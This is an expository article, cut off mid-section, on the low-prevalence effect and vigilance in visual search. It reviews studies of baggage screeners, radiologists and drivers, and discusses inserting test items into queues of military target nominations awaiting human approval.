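# The low-prevalence effect and synthetic threat insertion: from airport screening to weapon approval queues

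## Rare targets, inserted test items and the approval of weapon targets

An airport security screener checks X-ray images of bags and decides whether to let each bag through. Thousands of harmless bags may pass before one holds a gun or a bomb. An officer in a military headquarters reviews target nominations, which are proposals from a person or a machine to attack a particular object or person, and approves or rejects each one. If the people and software earlier in the process do their work well, most nominations are valid and the officer usually approves them.

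Airport screeners look for the rare bag that contains a weapon, and people who approve weapon targets look for the rare nomination that is invalid. People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Many airports test for such misses with software that inserts fake weapons into the images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A military could in principle test approvers in a similar way by inserting nominations that it knows to be invalid, though nobody appears to have published a trial.

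### Hits, misses and the two meanings of "target"

Prevalence is the share of inspected items that contain the target an inspector is looking for. In real work it can be very low. The article *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 115 cases per 100,000. It also cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

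In the psychology of search, a "target" is the thing the searcher hopes to find, but in a military headquarters it is something proposed for attack. The approving officer doesn't need to look for proposed targets, since every item in the queue is one. The officer has to find the invalid nominations, which are mistaken, outdated, unlawful or outside the orders in force. Approving a nomination therefore corresponds to clearing a bag at airport screening, because both amount to reporting that nothing was found, and a miss is the approval of an invalid nomination.

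The table shows the four possible outcomes for both jobs. The counts are invented and assume 1,000 items, 20 of them bad, for a prevalence of 2%.

| Outcome | Screener | Approving officer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Reports a bag that holds a threat | Rejects an invalid nomination | 14 |
| Miss | Clears a bag that holds a threat | Approves an invalid nomination | 6 |
| False alarm | Reports a harmless bag | Rejects a valid nomination | 49 |
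| Correct rejection | Clears a harmless bag | Approves a valid nomination | 931 |

("Correct rejection" is the textbook term, and what the observer rejects is the idea that a target is present. In the approval queue it therefore means a correct approval, unfortunately.)

The miss rate here is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and the false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Overall, the person is right 94.5% of the time, but somebody who cleared every item without looking would be right 98% of the time.

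Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates two reasons for a miss. Sensitivity (d′) is how well an observer can tell targets from non-targets, whatever their readiness to say "present". The criterion (c) is how much evidence they demand before saying it, and a conservative criterion demands more. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

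d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the counts in the table, d′ is about 2.17 and c about 0.56. A second screener who is just as good at telling threats from clutter, but wants more evidence before calling for a bag search, might have 10 hits, 10 misses, 15 false alarms and 965 correct rejections. Sensitivity is almost the same, at 2.16, but c is higher, at 1.08. The second screener misses half of the threats but is right more often overall, on 97.5% of the bags, because there are so few threats to miss.

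Real searchers shift in this direction when targets become rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that early studies generally found that hits and false alarms both fell at low prevalence and that "absent" answers came faster. A detection rate alone cannot show such a shift, and *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying on that single measure.

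### Rarity and time on task

Visual search means looking for a target among other objects. Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, give the examples of a friend's face in a crowd and keys in an office. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, define vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. The screener has to search within each bag and stay vigilant across the shift. The officer likewise has to search the material behind each nomination and still be vigilant when the two-hundredth arrives.

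The study of vigilance began during the Second World War, when British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recounts that they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why. He built a laboratory version of the task, in which a clock-like hand moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Observers spent two hours watching for the double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more gradually after that.

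This decline with time on task is called the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent used signal detection theory to argue that observers become stricter about reporting signals during a watch but do not lose sensitivity. His experiments with Margaret Gregory supported him. Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported a loss of sensitivity in 1963, and a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found such losses in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Klein and Feltmate describe more recent doubts about that conclusion,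 partly because observers in many of these studies gave very few false alarms.

They also take seriously the simpler explanation that the observer stops paying attention. An observer who looks away or daydreams produces no hits or false alarms for a while, and in the totals this is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Reflexive approval, which is approval without enough examination to notice a reason for refusal, would produce the same pattern in a queue of nominations, because the officer would reject hardly any, valid or invalid.

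The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are, whereas the vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been watching. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the late 1960s that varied both. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and observers looked for rows in which one disk was slightly larger. These targets made up between 2% and 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. Hits and false alarms both increased with that percentage. Both also tended to fall as the session went on, while sensitivity, averaged over the conditions, did not change.

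Declining performance over a work period and poorer detection of rare targets seem to be partly separate effects. Broadbent's research unit studied the decline, and the *Progress Report 1964-1970* of Britain's Medical Research Council concludes that training with an unrepresentative share of signals often explains declines that look like fatigue, but that changes in expectation do not explain all of the decline. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments that mix a common target and a rare one in the same session, so that the overall rate of targets, and presumably the searcher's alertness, is the same for both. People generally still do worse on the rare one. The two effects can add up, as *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* describes the disadvantage for rare targets as growing with time on the task.

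For the screener and the officer, rarity is probably a larger worry than a decline in detections over time. A radar blip vanishes if nobody notices it, but a bag image or a nomination can stay on the screen until somebody answers, and Broadbent concluded in *Decision and Stress* that detection of persistent signals does not decline over time. Evidence from workplaces is thin. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline, only four of them in real-world work. Two concerned radar. One of these, a brief report that omits even the number of participants, found a decline after 30 minutes for operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes for those searching for aircraft. The other found no decline among 16 operators.

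### Artificial signals, from radar to baggage

The radar study with 16 operators mixed simulated data into live air traffic, and the only study of baggage screeners among the four added simulated threats to the X-ray images. The technique is older than airport screening. In 1959 the US Naval Research Laboratory issued a report by Garvey, Taylor and Newlin on using "artificial signals" to improve monitoring performance. In 1964 Broadbent remarked that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals among the real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient.

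The suggestion rests on the finding that observers detect signals more accurately when signals are more frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even when the later signals were rare. The proportion of signals among everything the observer inspects seems to matter more than the number per hour. The MRC report credits this to work by W. P. Colquhoun in 1961, who found that efficiency can stay the same when the signal rate changes, provided the rate of non-signals changes in step. Artificial signals raise the proportion even when real submarines are rare.

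Inserted test items may also raise the number of false alarms. In the studies from Broadbent's unit, people who had got used to a high rate of signals detected more of them but also reported more that were not there. The unit advised that a foreman or a chief petty officer should not treat false reports as "heinous crimes", since some of them may be necessary for full efficiency. How many are acceptable depends on the work. A false alarm at an airport leads to a bag search, whereas one in an approval queue prevents or delays a lawful attack, which commanders may be much less willing to tolerate.

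Computers later made the idea practical at airports. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts stored pictures of weapons or bombs, called fictional threat items, into the X-ray images a screener inspects at work and records the screener's response. The wider term "seeded item" covers any test item with a known answer placed among real work, including an invalid nomination planted in an approval queue. Laboratory papers call such an item a probe or a catch trial.

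### How a nomination reaches the person who approves it

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on American military use of AI, gives a hypothetical example of the steps leading to an approval. The example is simpler than any real procedure, but it shows at which step a human makes the decision.

Intelligence analysts ask a software system to identify targets in an area. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts to produce a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians and their surroundings for each target. A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The system pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already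 on station. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new estimate of civilian harm. The authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to bystanders.

By the time a nomination reaches the approving officer, several stages have already filtered and summarised the evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and they want operators to review each machine-generated target carefully at every stage. Because of the same filtering, invalid nominations should be uncommon among those the officer sees. The comparison with baggage screening depends on how uncommon they are, which must vary between operations, and it does not apply to an officer who finds grounds to refuse every third nomination.

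The comparison is also loose because a gun in a bag appears somewhere in the X-ray image, however badly the angle hides it, while a nomination may be invalid for a reason that appears nowhere in the file. For instance, a family may have moved into the building the night before without any sensor detecting it, and the approver could not catch that however carefully they checked the file. A seeded nomination is therefore a fair test only if the file contains the reason to refuse it.

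### Measuring attention and improving it

A seeded item might serve two purposes, the first of which is measurement. Real misses mostly go unrecorded. A screener who clears a bag with a gun in it will usually never hear about it, and an officer may learn of a wrongful approval months later or not at all. Even with perfect records, each person would see few real cases from which to estimate a miss rate. A seeded item has a known answer, so every response to it can be scored immediately as a hit or a miss. False alarms have to be measured on ordinary items. This is manageable at an airport, because a bag search shows whether the bag was harmless. For a rejected nomination, somebody would have to establish whether it had been valid.

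Seeded items are also meant to improve performance. They raise the share of bad items that people see, which might make them more willing to report one. Seeding allows immediate feedback, which is rare in real work and helped Mackworth's observers when exhortation did not. People who know that any item may be a test may also take more care.

An airport could measure its screeners' misses accurately for years without reducing them. Screeners could also learn what the fictional items look like and report more of those without detecting more real weapons, so their scores would rise but become a less accurate measure of real detection. Measurement and improvement also require different numbers of fictional items. Measuring ordinary attention requires few, so that the work stays as it was, while an improvement that relies on higher prevalence requires enough to change what people expect to find.

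## How much more often rare targets are missed

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, reported a fourfold rise in misses on an artificial baggage-screening task when targets were rare. Observers looked for tools in displays that loosely resembled X-ray images, with semi-transparent grey photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays held one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. They could look at each display for as long as they liked, so the misses were not due to targets disappearing, as radar blips do.

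At 1% prevalence, there are few targets from which to estimate a miss rate, but the gap also appeared in a control experiment of 4,000 trials, where people missed 41% of rare targets and 11% of common ones. In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets of different rarity. People missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of the intermediate kind and 52% of the rarest.

### Further laboratory searches

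Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the comparison with tidier displays of 3 to 18 objects that did not overlap. Ten young adults missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%, even though they had been told that the job was like airport security, that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically. Ten others, who could correct their previous answer, missed only 10% of the rare tools after corrections, which started a dispute over whether such misses are motor errors.

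False alarms were below 1% in that experiment, too few to show whether people had changed their criterion. In 2007 Wolfe and another group of colleagues used X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search and produce more false alarms. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) describes the result as a more conservative criterion with no loss of sensitivity. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and pairs of people searching together, and only bursts of frequent targets reduced the effect.

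In most of these experiments the rare and common targets appeared in different pictures, so some of the gap could come from the pictures themselves. Goodhew and Edwards removed that possibility by showing the same 16 gun images at both prevalences. Their 380 online participants searched arrays of ten everyday objects, some overlapping. They missed 13.9% of those guns when 4% of the arrays contained a gun and 5.4% when half did.

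Participants were 20 to 80 years old, and the effect was slightly smaller in older people. The correlation with age was −0.13, too weak to help in choosing screeners. Older participants tended to search longer before answering "absent", which helped them, but their slower processing of the images was a disadvantage.

### Very rare items in a mobile game

Studying very rare targets takes tens of thousands of trials, and a laboratory can hardly keep volunteers for that long. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) instead used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for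 targets that appeared more than 1% of the time.

Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 1% to 0.1% therefore reduces detection about as much as going from 10% to 1%, even though the first change looks trivial.

These frequencies are for individual items, and the share of bags containing anything illegal was higher. The game's results therefore apply to searchers who regularly find other targets but rarely see a particular one, which is common in real work. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a possible sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, compared with a cancer rate of about 0.5%.

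Rarity may not explain the whole gap. The game compared different items, and some may have been harder to see than others. A player who has seen an item only once or twice may also barely know what it looks like. And people playing on a phone have much less reason to be careful than a radiologist does.

### Radiologists and security officers

The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of an urban hospital. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience took part, and each inserted case went to only one of them. The cases carried fictitious names and record numbers, and radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report.

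In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them, so all 15 were visible.

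The comparison between 30% and 12% is more informative than the 30% alone, because both rates come from the same cases. The 30% is not a good estimate of these radiologists' usual miss rate, because Evans and colleagues chose cases of varying difficulty. Some were earlier mammograms that a radiologist had originally passed as normal, with a cancer that was visible only in hindsight.

In the laboratory, a false alarm also had no consequences, because there was no patient to call back for further tests. This alone could have made the radiologists readier to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Their reply answers the concern that radiologists tried less hard in the clinic, but not the one about false alarms.

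The radiologists' false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Putting the pooled rates into the formulas for d′ and c gives a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists demanded more evidence in the clinic. But d′ was also lower there, at 1.37 against 1.79. With only 50 cancers, this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, interruptions or hurried reading in the clinic might explain it just as well as rarity does.

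The study also raised the prevalence of cancer in the clinic from about 0.3% to about 1%, so roughly seven of every ten cancers the radiologists saw during those months were inserted. The curve from Airport Scanner suggests that a threefold rise has a substantial effect at any starting prevalence, although Evans and colleagues thought this one was too small to matter. Radiologists may therefore miss even more of such cases in ordinary screening than the 30% measured in the study.

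In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. This result does not rule out more misses at low prevalence, because they measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarises how well a reader separates diseased from healthy images across all possible criteria. The area stays the same when only the criterion moves, so a reader could miss many more cancers at low prevalence, raise fewer false alarms and still get the same score. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that would fit a shift in criterion.

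The effect also occurs in airport staff. Goodhew and Edwards cite work by Wolfe and others, published in 2013, in which newly trained US transportation security officers searched simulated bag images and missed more threats when threats were rare. They did better after a block with frequent threats. Godwin (2009) also found the effect in airport screeners, in a thesis. Both findings come from experiments, and it is much harder to tell how large the effect is at a checkpoint. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a matching test in which threats were common, we can't tell how much rarity contributed.

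Professional experience evidently does not remove the low-prevalence effect, but it may reduce it. Testing this would require giving experts and novices the same images at the same prevalences. The gap for mammographers cannot be compared with the gap for students looking for tools, because the two groups searched different images.

### Roads, surveillance and faces

All of these searches use still images that the searcher can examine at leisure. Kosovicheva and colleagues instead showed drivers clips from dashboard cameras, each a third of a second long, and asked whether there was a hazard that would need a response, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Sixteen drivers missed 39.7% of the hazards when hazards appeared in 4% of the clips, and 18.2% when they appeared in half.

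False alarms, by contrast, fell from 8.6% when hazards were common to 1.4% when they were rare. Sensitivity hardly changed, while the criterion, c, rose from 0.24 to 0.99. This is much cleaner evidence for a change of criterion than the mammography study provides, because the task and the setting stayed the same.

Near-collisions are rare in real driving, so comparing common hazards with very common ones reveals little about how often drivers miss them. Kosovicheva and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 32 drivers at prevalences of 10% and 1%. The miss rate rose from 36.6% at 10% prevalence to 56.9% at 1%. The second figure is rough, because each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so a single miss changed that driver's rate by 20 percentage points. Before starting, half of the drivers read that people often miss rare events and that they should look out for them,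 but this warning made no significant difference.

On the road task, the gap nearly disappeared when drivers no longer received feedback after each clip on whether they had been right. But feedback is not necessary in every task, since Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without it, as did Goodhew and Edwards. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine the question in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

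Surveillance is closer to the old radar watch, since events arrive in a continuous stream and observers don't have to respond at set moments. Carnegie Mellon University's press release *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes experiments that simulated a bank of security cameras. People missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours and 25% when there were 25. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as somebody brandishing a knife, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). With two threats in a session, though, each person's miss rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

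Paavola and Moore (2025) used a more abstract task in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, a conference abstract prompted by the work of lifeguards. Participants watched 8 to 20 grey disks that kept fading and brightening, and had to notice when one stayed faint for too long. They did worse when the probability of such an event was 0.25 than when it was 0.75, though 0.25 is not rare in the usual sense.

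Paavola and Moore hoped an extra task would help, so they also asked half of the participants to report a red circle that flashed up now and then. The low-prevalence effect shrank, but only because people missed more of the common events. They missed as many rare ones as before. A smaller gap between the miss rates for rare and common targets therefore doesn't prove that people have become better at finding the rare ones.

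*Determinants of Face Recognition* describes face-matching tests that leave the sought person out of some trials, because a police line-up may not include the culprit. At a passport desk, by contrast, nearly every traveller matches the photograph, and the border guard has to notice the rare one who does not. The guard's task is closer to that of an officer approving nominations.

### Comparing the sizes

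The table converts the main comparisons into additional misses for every 100 targets present.

| Study | Target | Prevalence, rare and common | Missed when rare | Missed when common | Additional misses per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | Tools among overlapping objects | 1% and 50% | 30% | 7% | 23 |
| Fleck and Mitroff | Tools among separate objects | 2% and 50% | 31% | 10% | 21 |
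| Goodhew and Edwards | Guns among everyday objects | 4% and 50% | 13.9% | 5.4% | 8.5 |
| Evans and colleagues | Breast cancers | About 1% and 50% | 30% | 12% | 18 |
| Kosovicheva and colleagues | Road hazards | 4% and 50% | 39.7% | 18.2% | 21.5 |
| Kosovicheva and colleagues | Road hazards | 1% and 10% | 56.9% | 36.6% | 20.3 |

The famous fourfold rise in the first row is so large in large part because people missed few of the tools when they were common. In the last row, misses rise by only a little more than half, yet almost as many additional targets go unreported as in the first row. The additional misses are probably a better measure than the ratio for anyone who has to live with the consequences.

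Five of the six comparisons show between 18 and 23 additional misses per 100 targets. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the studies differ in difficulty, feedback and the prevalences they compare. The sixth comparison shows 8.5 additional misses, and it has by far the most participants and used the same images at both prevalences. An estimate of about 20 may therefore be somewhat high for an easy search, although nothing here suggests that the effect is close to zero.

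### Events rarer than one in a thousand

Most laboratory work stops at a prevalence of 1% or 2%. Breast cancer is rarer, at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and about one per 1,000 in Australia. Lower prevalences are hard to study mostly because they require so many trials. Showing somebody 20 targets takes 40 trials at 50% prevalence, 2,000 at 1% and 20,000 at 0.1%. At three seconds each, 20,000 trials take nearly 17 hours. Even then, 20 targets give only a rough estimate of a person's miss rate. If the true rate were 30%, chance could easily produce a measured rate of 10% or 50%.

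The laboratory results do support the prediction that people will miss more targets as targets become rarer. Misses rose as prevalence fell from 50% to 10% and then to 2%, and Kosovicheva and colleagues found a stricter criterion at 1% than at 4%. There is no sign that further rarity stops mattering below some prevalence, and the game data suggest that people miss a large share of targets under 0.15%.

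The experiments are much weaker evidence of how many targets people would miss at a prevalence of one in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand. The logarithmic curve cannot hold at every prevalence, because it would eventually predict a detection rate below zero. Searching is also a different experience when targets are that rare. At 1% prevalence and three seconds a trial, a volunteer meets a target about every five minutes and can form an impression of how often they turn up. A screener may go for months without seeing a real bomb, so their expectations must come from training, news reports and colleagues, or from fictional threat items if the airport uses them.

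For an approval queue, it is uncertain whether the relevant prevalence is that of all invalid nominations or that of each reason for invalidity. Suppose that 2% of nominations are invalid, which is within the range that laboratories have studied, and that there are 20 equally common reasons. An officer would then meet each reason in only one nomination in a thousand. If officers check for each reason separately, as players of Airport Scanner had to recognise each illegal item, the lower figure may be the relevant one. An officer who looks for anything out of place might do better, but none of these experiments tested people reading a file.

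## Why rarity makes people miss targets

Psychologists have proposed four main explanations for the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people may adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target. They may stop looking sooner, because rarity lowers their quitting threshold, the point at which they give up and answer "absent". Search guidance, which steers attention towards things that resemble the expected target, may weaken. Or people may see the target but press the "absent" key out of habit.

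An officer reviewing nominations could go wrong in any of these ways. Suppose a photograph in the file shows children's bicycles outside a building that the nomination describes as an empty warehouse. An officer with a strict criterion sees the bicycles but decides they prove nothing. One who quits early approves the nomination before opening the photograph. One with weak guidance opens it, studies the vehicles and the roof, and never looks at the bicycles. One who approves from habit notices the bicycles just after approving the nomination.

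All four mistakes count as misses, so researchers can't distinguish them by miss rate alone. They also look at false alarms, response times and eye movements, because the explanations make different predictions about these.

| Proposed cause | False alarms | Response times | Eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | Fewer | Slower "present" answers | The eyes land on the target, but the searcher rejects it |
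| Early quitting | Somewhat fewer, because the searcher examines fewer items | Faster "absent" answers | The eyes never reach the target |
| Weaker guidance | About the same | Slower "present" answers | The eyes reach the target late or not at all |
| Habitual keypress | About the same | Fast "absent" answers, then a slower answer on the next trial | The eyes land on the target |

### The best criterion for a rare target

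Demanding more evidence when targets are rare is not necessarily a mistake. Signal detection theory treats whatever the observer gets from an item as a single quantity of evidence, x. Across many items, x follows one bell curve for items with a target and another for items without. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres lie d′ apart. Let x be zero halfway between the two centres. An observer who answers "present" whenever x exceeds c then has a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F of

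H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a proportion. This is the reverse of z, and the two equations are simply the earlier formulas for d′ and c, solved for H and F.

Now suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The best policy is to answer "present" whenever a target is more likely than not. Before the observer looks, the odds of a target are p/(1 − p), where p is the prevalence. Evidence of x multiplies those odds by e^(d′x), so they become even when d′x equals ln[(1 − p)/p]. The best criterion is therefore

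c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For an observer with a d′ of 2.5, the best c at a prevalence of 50% is zero, because the logarithm is zero. The observer then gets about 89% hits and 11% false alarms. At a prevalence of 1%, the best c is about 1.84. False alarms fall to about 0.1%, but hits fall to about 28%, so the observer misses about 72% of the targets while looking just as carefully as before.

The next table applies these rates to 10,000 items, 100 of which contain a target.

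| Policy | Misses | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best criterion for 1% prevalence | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Best criterion for 50% prevalence | 11 | 1,046 | 1,057 |
| Always answer "absent" | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If all that matters is being right as often as possible, looking at the items at all saves only 18 mistakes in 10,000.

Real observers seem to shift their criterion less than the formula's ideal. When Kosovicheva and colleagues reduced road hazards from 50% to 4% of clips, the drivers' criterion rose by 0.75, compared with an ideal rise of about 1.3 for their d′ of about 2.4. The group averages from Fleck and Mitroff give a rise of about 0.78 between 50% and 2% prevalence, compared with an ideal of 1.04, but this estimate is very rough because it rests on about a dozen false alarms. Those observers were already fairly strict at 50% prevalence, so their criterion at 2% was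 above the ideal despite the smaller shift.

In real work a miss and a false alarm are hardly ever equally bad. If a miss is k times as costly as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − p)/(kp)] / d′

At 1% prevalence, a k of 99 brings c back to zero, so the observer should be as ready to report a target as if half of the items contained one. Missing a bomb is surely more than 99 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, so a screener should probably report far more bags than someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. For weapon approvals, the formula does not determine k, so someone would have to decide how many delayed lawful attacks are as bad as one wrongful attack.

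Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that rewarding people for finding targets reduced the low-prevalence effect. Volunteers in most other experiments lose nothing by missing a tool or a letter, so their reluctance to report a target may be partly a sensible response to low stakes.

### Deciding about an item and deciding to stop

The c in these formulas describes the final answer about a whole image. It can rise because the observer became stricter about each object or because they looked at fewer objects. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separated these possibilities in what researchers now call the dual-threshold model. In this model, a searcher examines objects one at a time. The identification threshold is how much evidence the searcher needs to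 call an object a target, and the quitting threshold is how long they keep looking if they find no target. When targets become rare, the identification threshold rises and the quitting threshold falls, and both changes produce misses.

Wolfe and Van Wert tested the model partly by raising target prevalence to 98%. People gave more false alarms and took longer to answer "absent", the opposite of what happens when targets are rare. In another experiment, prevalence changed gradually, and both the criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" changed with it, but d′ did not.

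Differences between people also suggest that how soon they quit searching affects their accuracy. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 students looked for a T among similar shapes, with a T present in 10% of trials. Students who took longer to answer "absent" tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79 between that time and hits minus false alarms. The correlation between accuracy and visual working memory was only 0.29.

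Slowing people down would not necessarily make them better searchers. Slower responses, enforced with "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, were among the changes that did not help in experiments by Wolfe's group. Fleck and Mitroff objected that the volunteers may have avoided the tickets by waiting before they began to search. An officer who must keep a file open for a minimum time could also wait before starting to review it.

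Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an earlier experiment with 10% prevalence in which people had never looked directly at 76% of the targets they missed and had looked at the other 24% without reporting them. The balance may be different in radiology. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which more than a third of missed cancers were in places where the radiologist's gaze had not stopped, so radiologists may have looked at and dismissed many of the others.

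There is good evidence that people also become stricter about calling an inspected object a target. In a conference abstract, Collins and Schmidt cite research from 2015 in which people failed to recognise rare targets they were looking straight at. In some of that research, the images appeared in rapid succession, so nobody could end a search early.

In a common model of how people judge a single object, evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "distractor" (a non-target). *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes how low prevalence moves the starting point towards the distractor boundary, so the searcher needs little evidence to dismiss an object and a lot to accept it as a target. In the eye-tracking experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, people looked more briefly at distractors and for longer at targets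 when targets were rare, which fits this account.

In real searches, people often have to learn how long to keep looking without being told when they have missed a target. Many models assume that they learn from such feedback, but Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, suggest that they go by how long it usually takes to find a target. They tested this by secretly introducing a target near the point where a volunteer was looking, which let them control the length of each successful search without changing the kind of display. The average time to find a target affected when people gave up on displays without one, but the variability of that time did not. If approving officers learn in the same way, planted nominations with an obvious fault on the first page could teach them to stop reading there.

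### Searches that nobody can quit

A guard watching a bank of cameras searches continuously and never ends the search by answering "absent". If early quitting caused most of the low-prevalence effect, the effect should be much smaller in searches like this. Becker and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024.

In the first, 193 online participants looked for a T or an L among 24 similar shapes. Some saw a series of still displays for six seconds each. Others watched a continuous 24-minute animation in which each shape drifted across the screen in about six seconds. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. Overall, people found 43.5% of the rarer targets and 48.4% of the more common ones, and the gap was about the same for still and moving displays.

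In the second experiment, 115 people looked for both letters in the same session. One letter appeared in 40% of the periods and the other in 10%, so half of all periods contained a target. Giving up early should have made people miss the same share of both letters, but they found the more common letter 41.4% of the times it appeared and the rarer one only 36.8% of the times.

Becker and colleagues explain the results with an older two-stage model of search. In this model, the visual system first gives every object a level of activation, which is higher for objects that stand out or resemble the target. Only objects above an activation threshold then get the closer inspection needed to identify a target. The searcher answers "absent" after inspecting all of these without finding one. If rarity raises the threshold, the searcher inspects fewer objects. The search then ends sooner in a still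 image, which looks like early quitting, while a moving display takes just as long to search but more targets drift past uninspected.

The explanation is plausible, but Becker and colleagues inferred the change in activation from misses rather than measuring it. They also had no eye tracking, so participants watching the animation could have "quit" by looking away. A stricter criterion for each object would also produce misses in both kinds of display. It should reduce false alarms too, but in the first experiment these did not differ detectably between the two prevalences. The false alarm rate with moving displays was only 1.6% overall, which left little room for a fall, but with still displays it was 18.7%, so a fall could have appeared there.

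Miss rates at 10% and 40% prevalence differed by only about five percentage points in both experiments, a far smaller gap than in most studies that compare rare targets with targets at 50%. The gap may be small because 10% and 40% are not very far apart. Comparing two gaps this small is also a weak test of whether they are equal.

The activation threshold determines how many objects get a closer look, while search guidance determines which ones get it first. If people prepare less well for rare targets, they should take longer to find them. In the experiment with two letters, people took longer to find the rarer letter in still displays (3.75 seconds, compared with 3.46), but not in moving ones. Hadjipanayi and colleagues also found that when people searched for several targets, the rarer a target was, the slower they were and the more often they missed it.

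Slower detection could equally mean that the searcher needed more evidence after reaching the target, so the evidence for weaker guidance is less strong than the evidence for a stricter criterion or early quitting. Weaker guidance may still matter for nominations, because an officer must look for many possible faults and may hardly think of the unusual ones.

### A key pressed too soon

In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses in these experiments are mistaken key presses. They suggested that after answering "absent" hundreds of times, volunteers press that key before they can stop themselves, then realise a moment later that a tool was on the screen.

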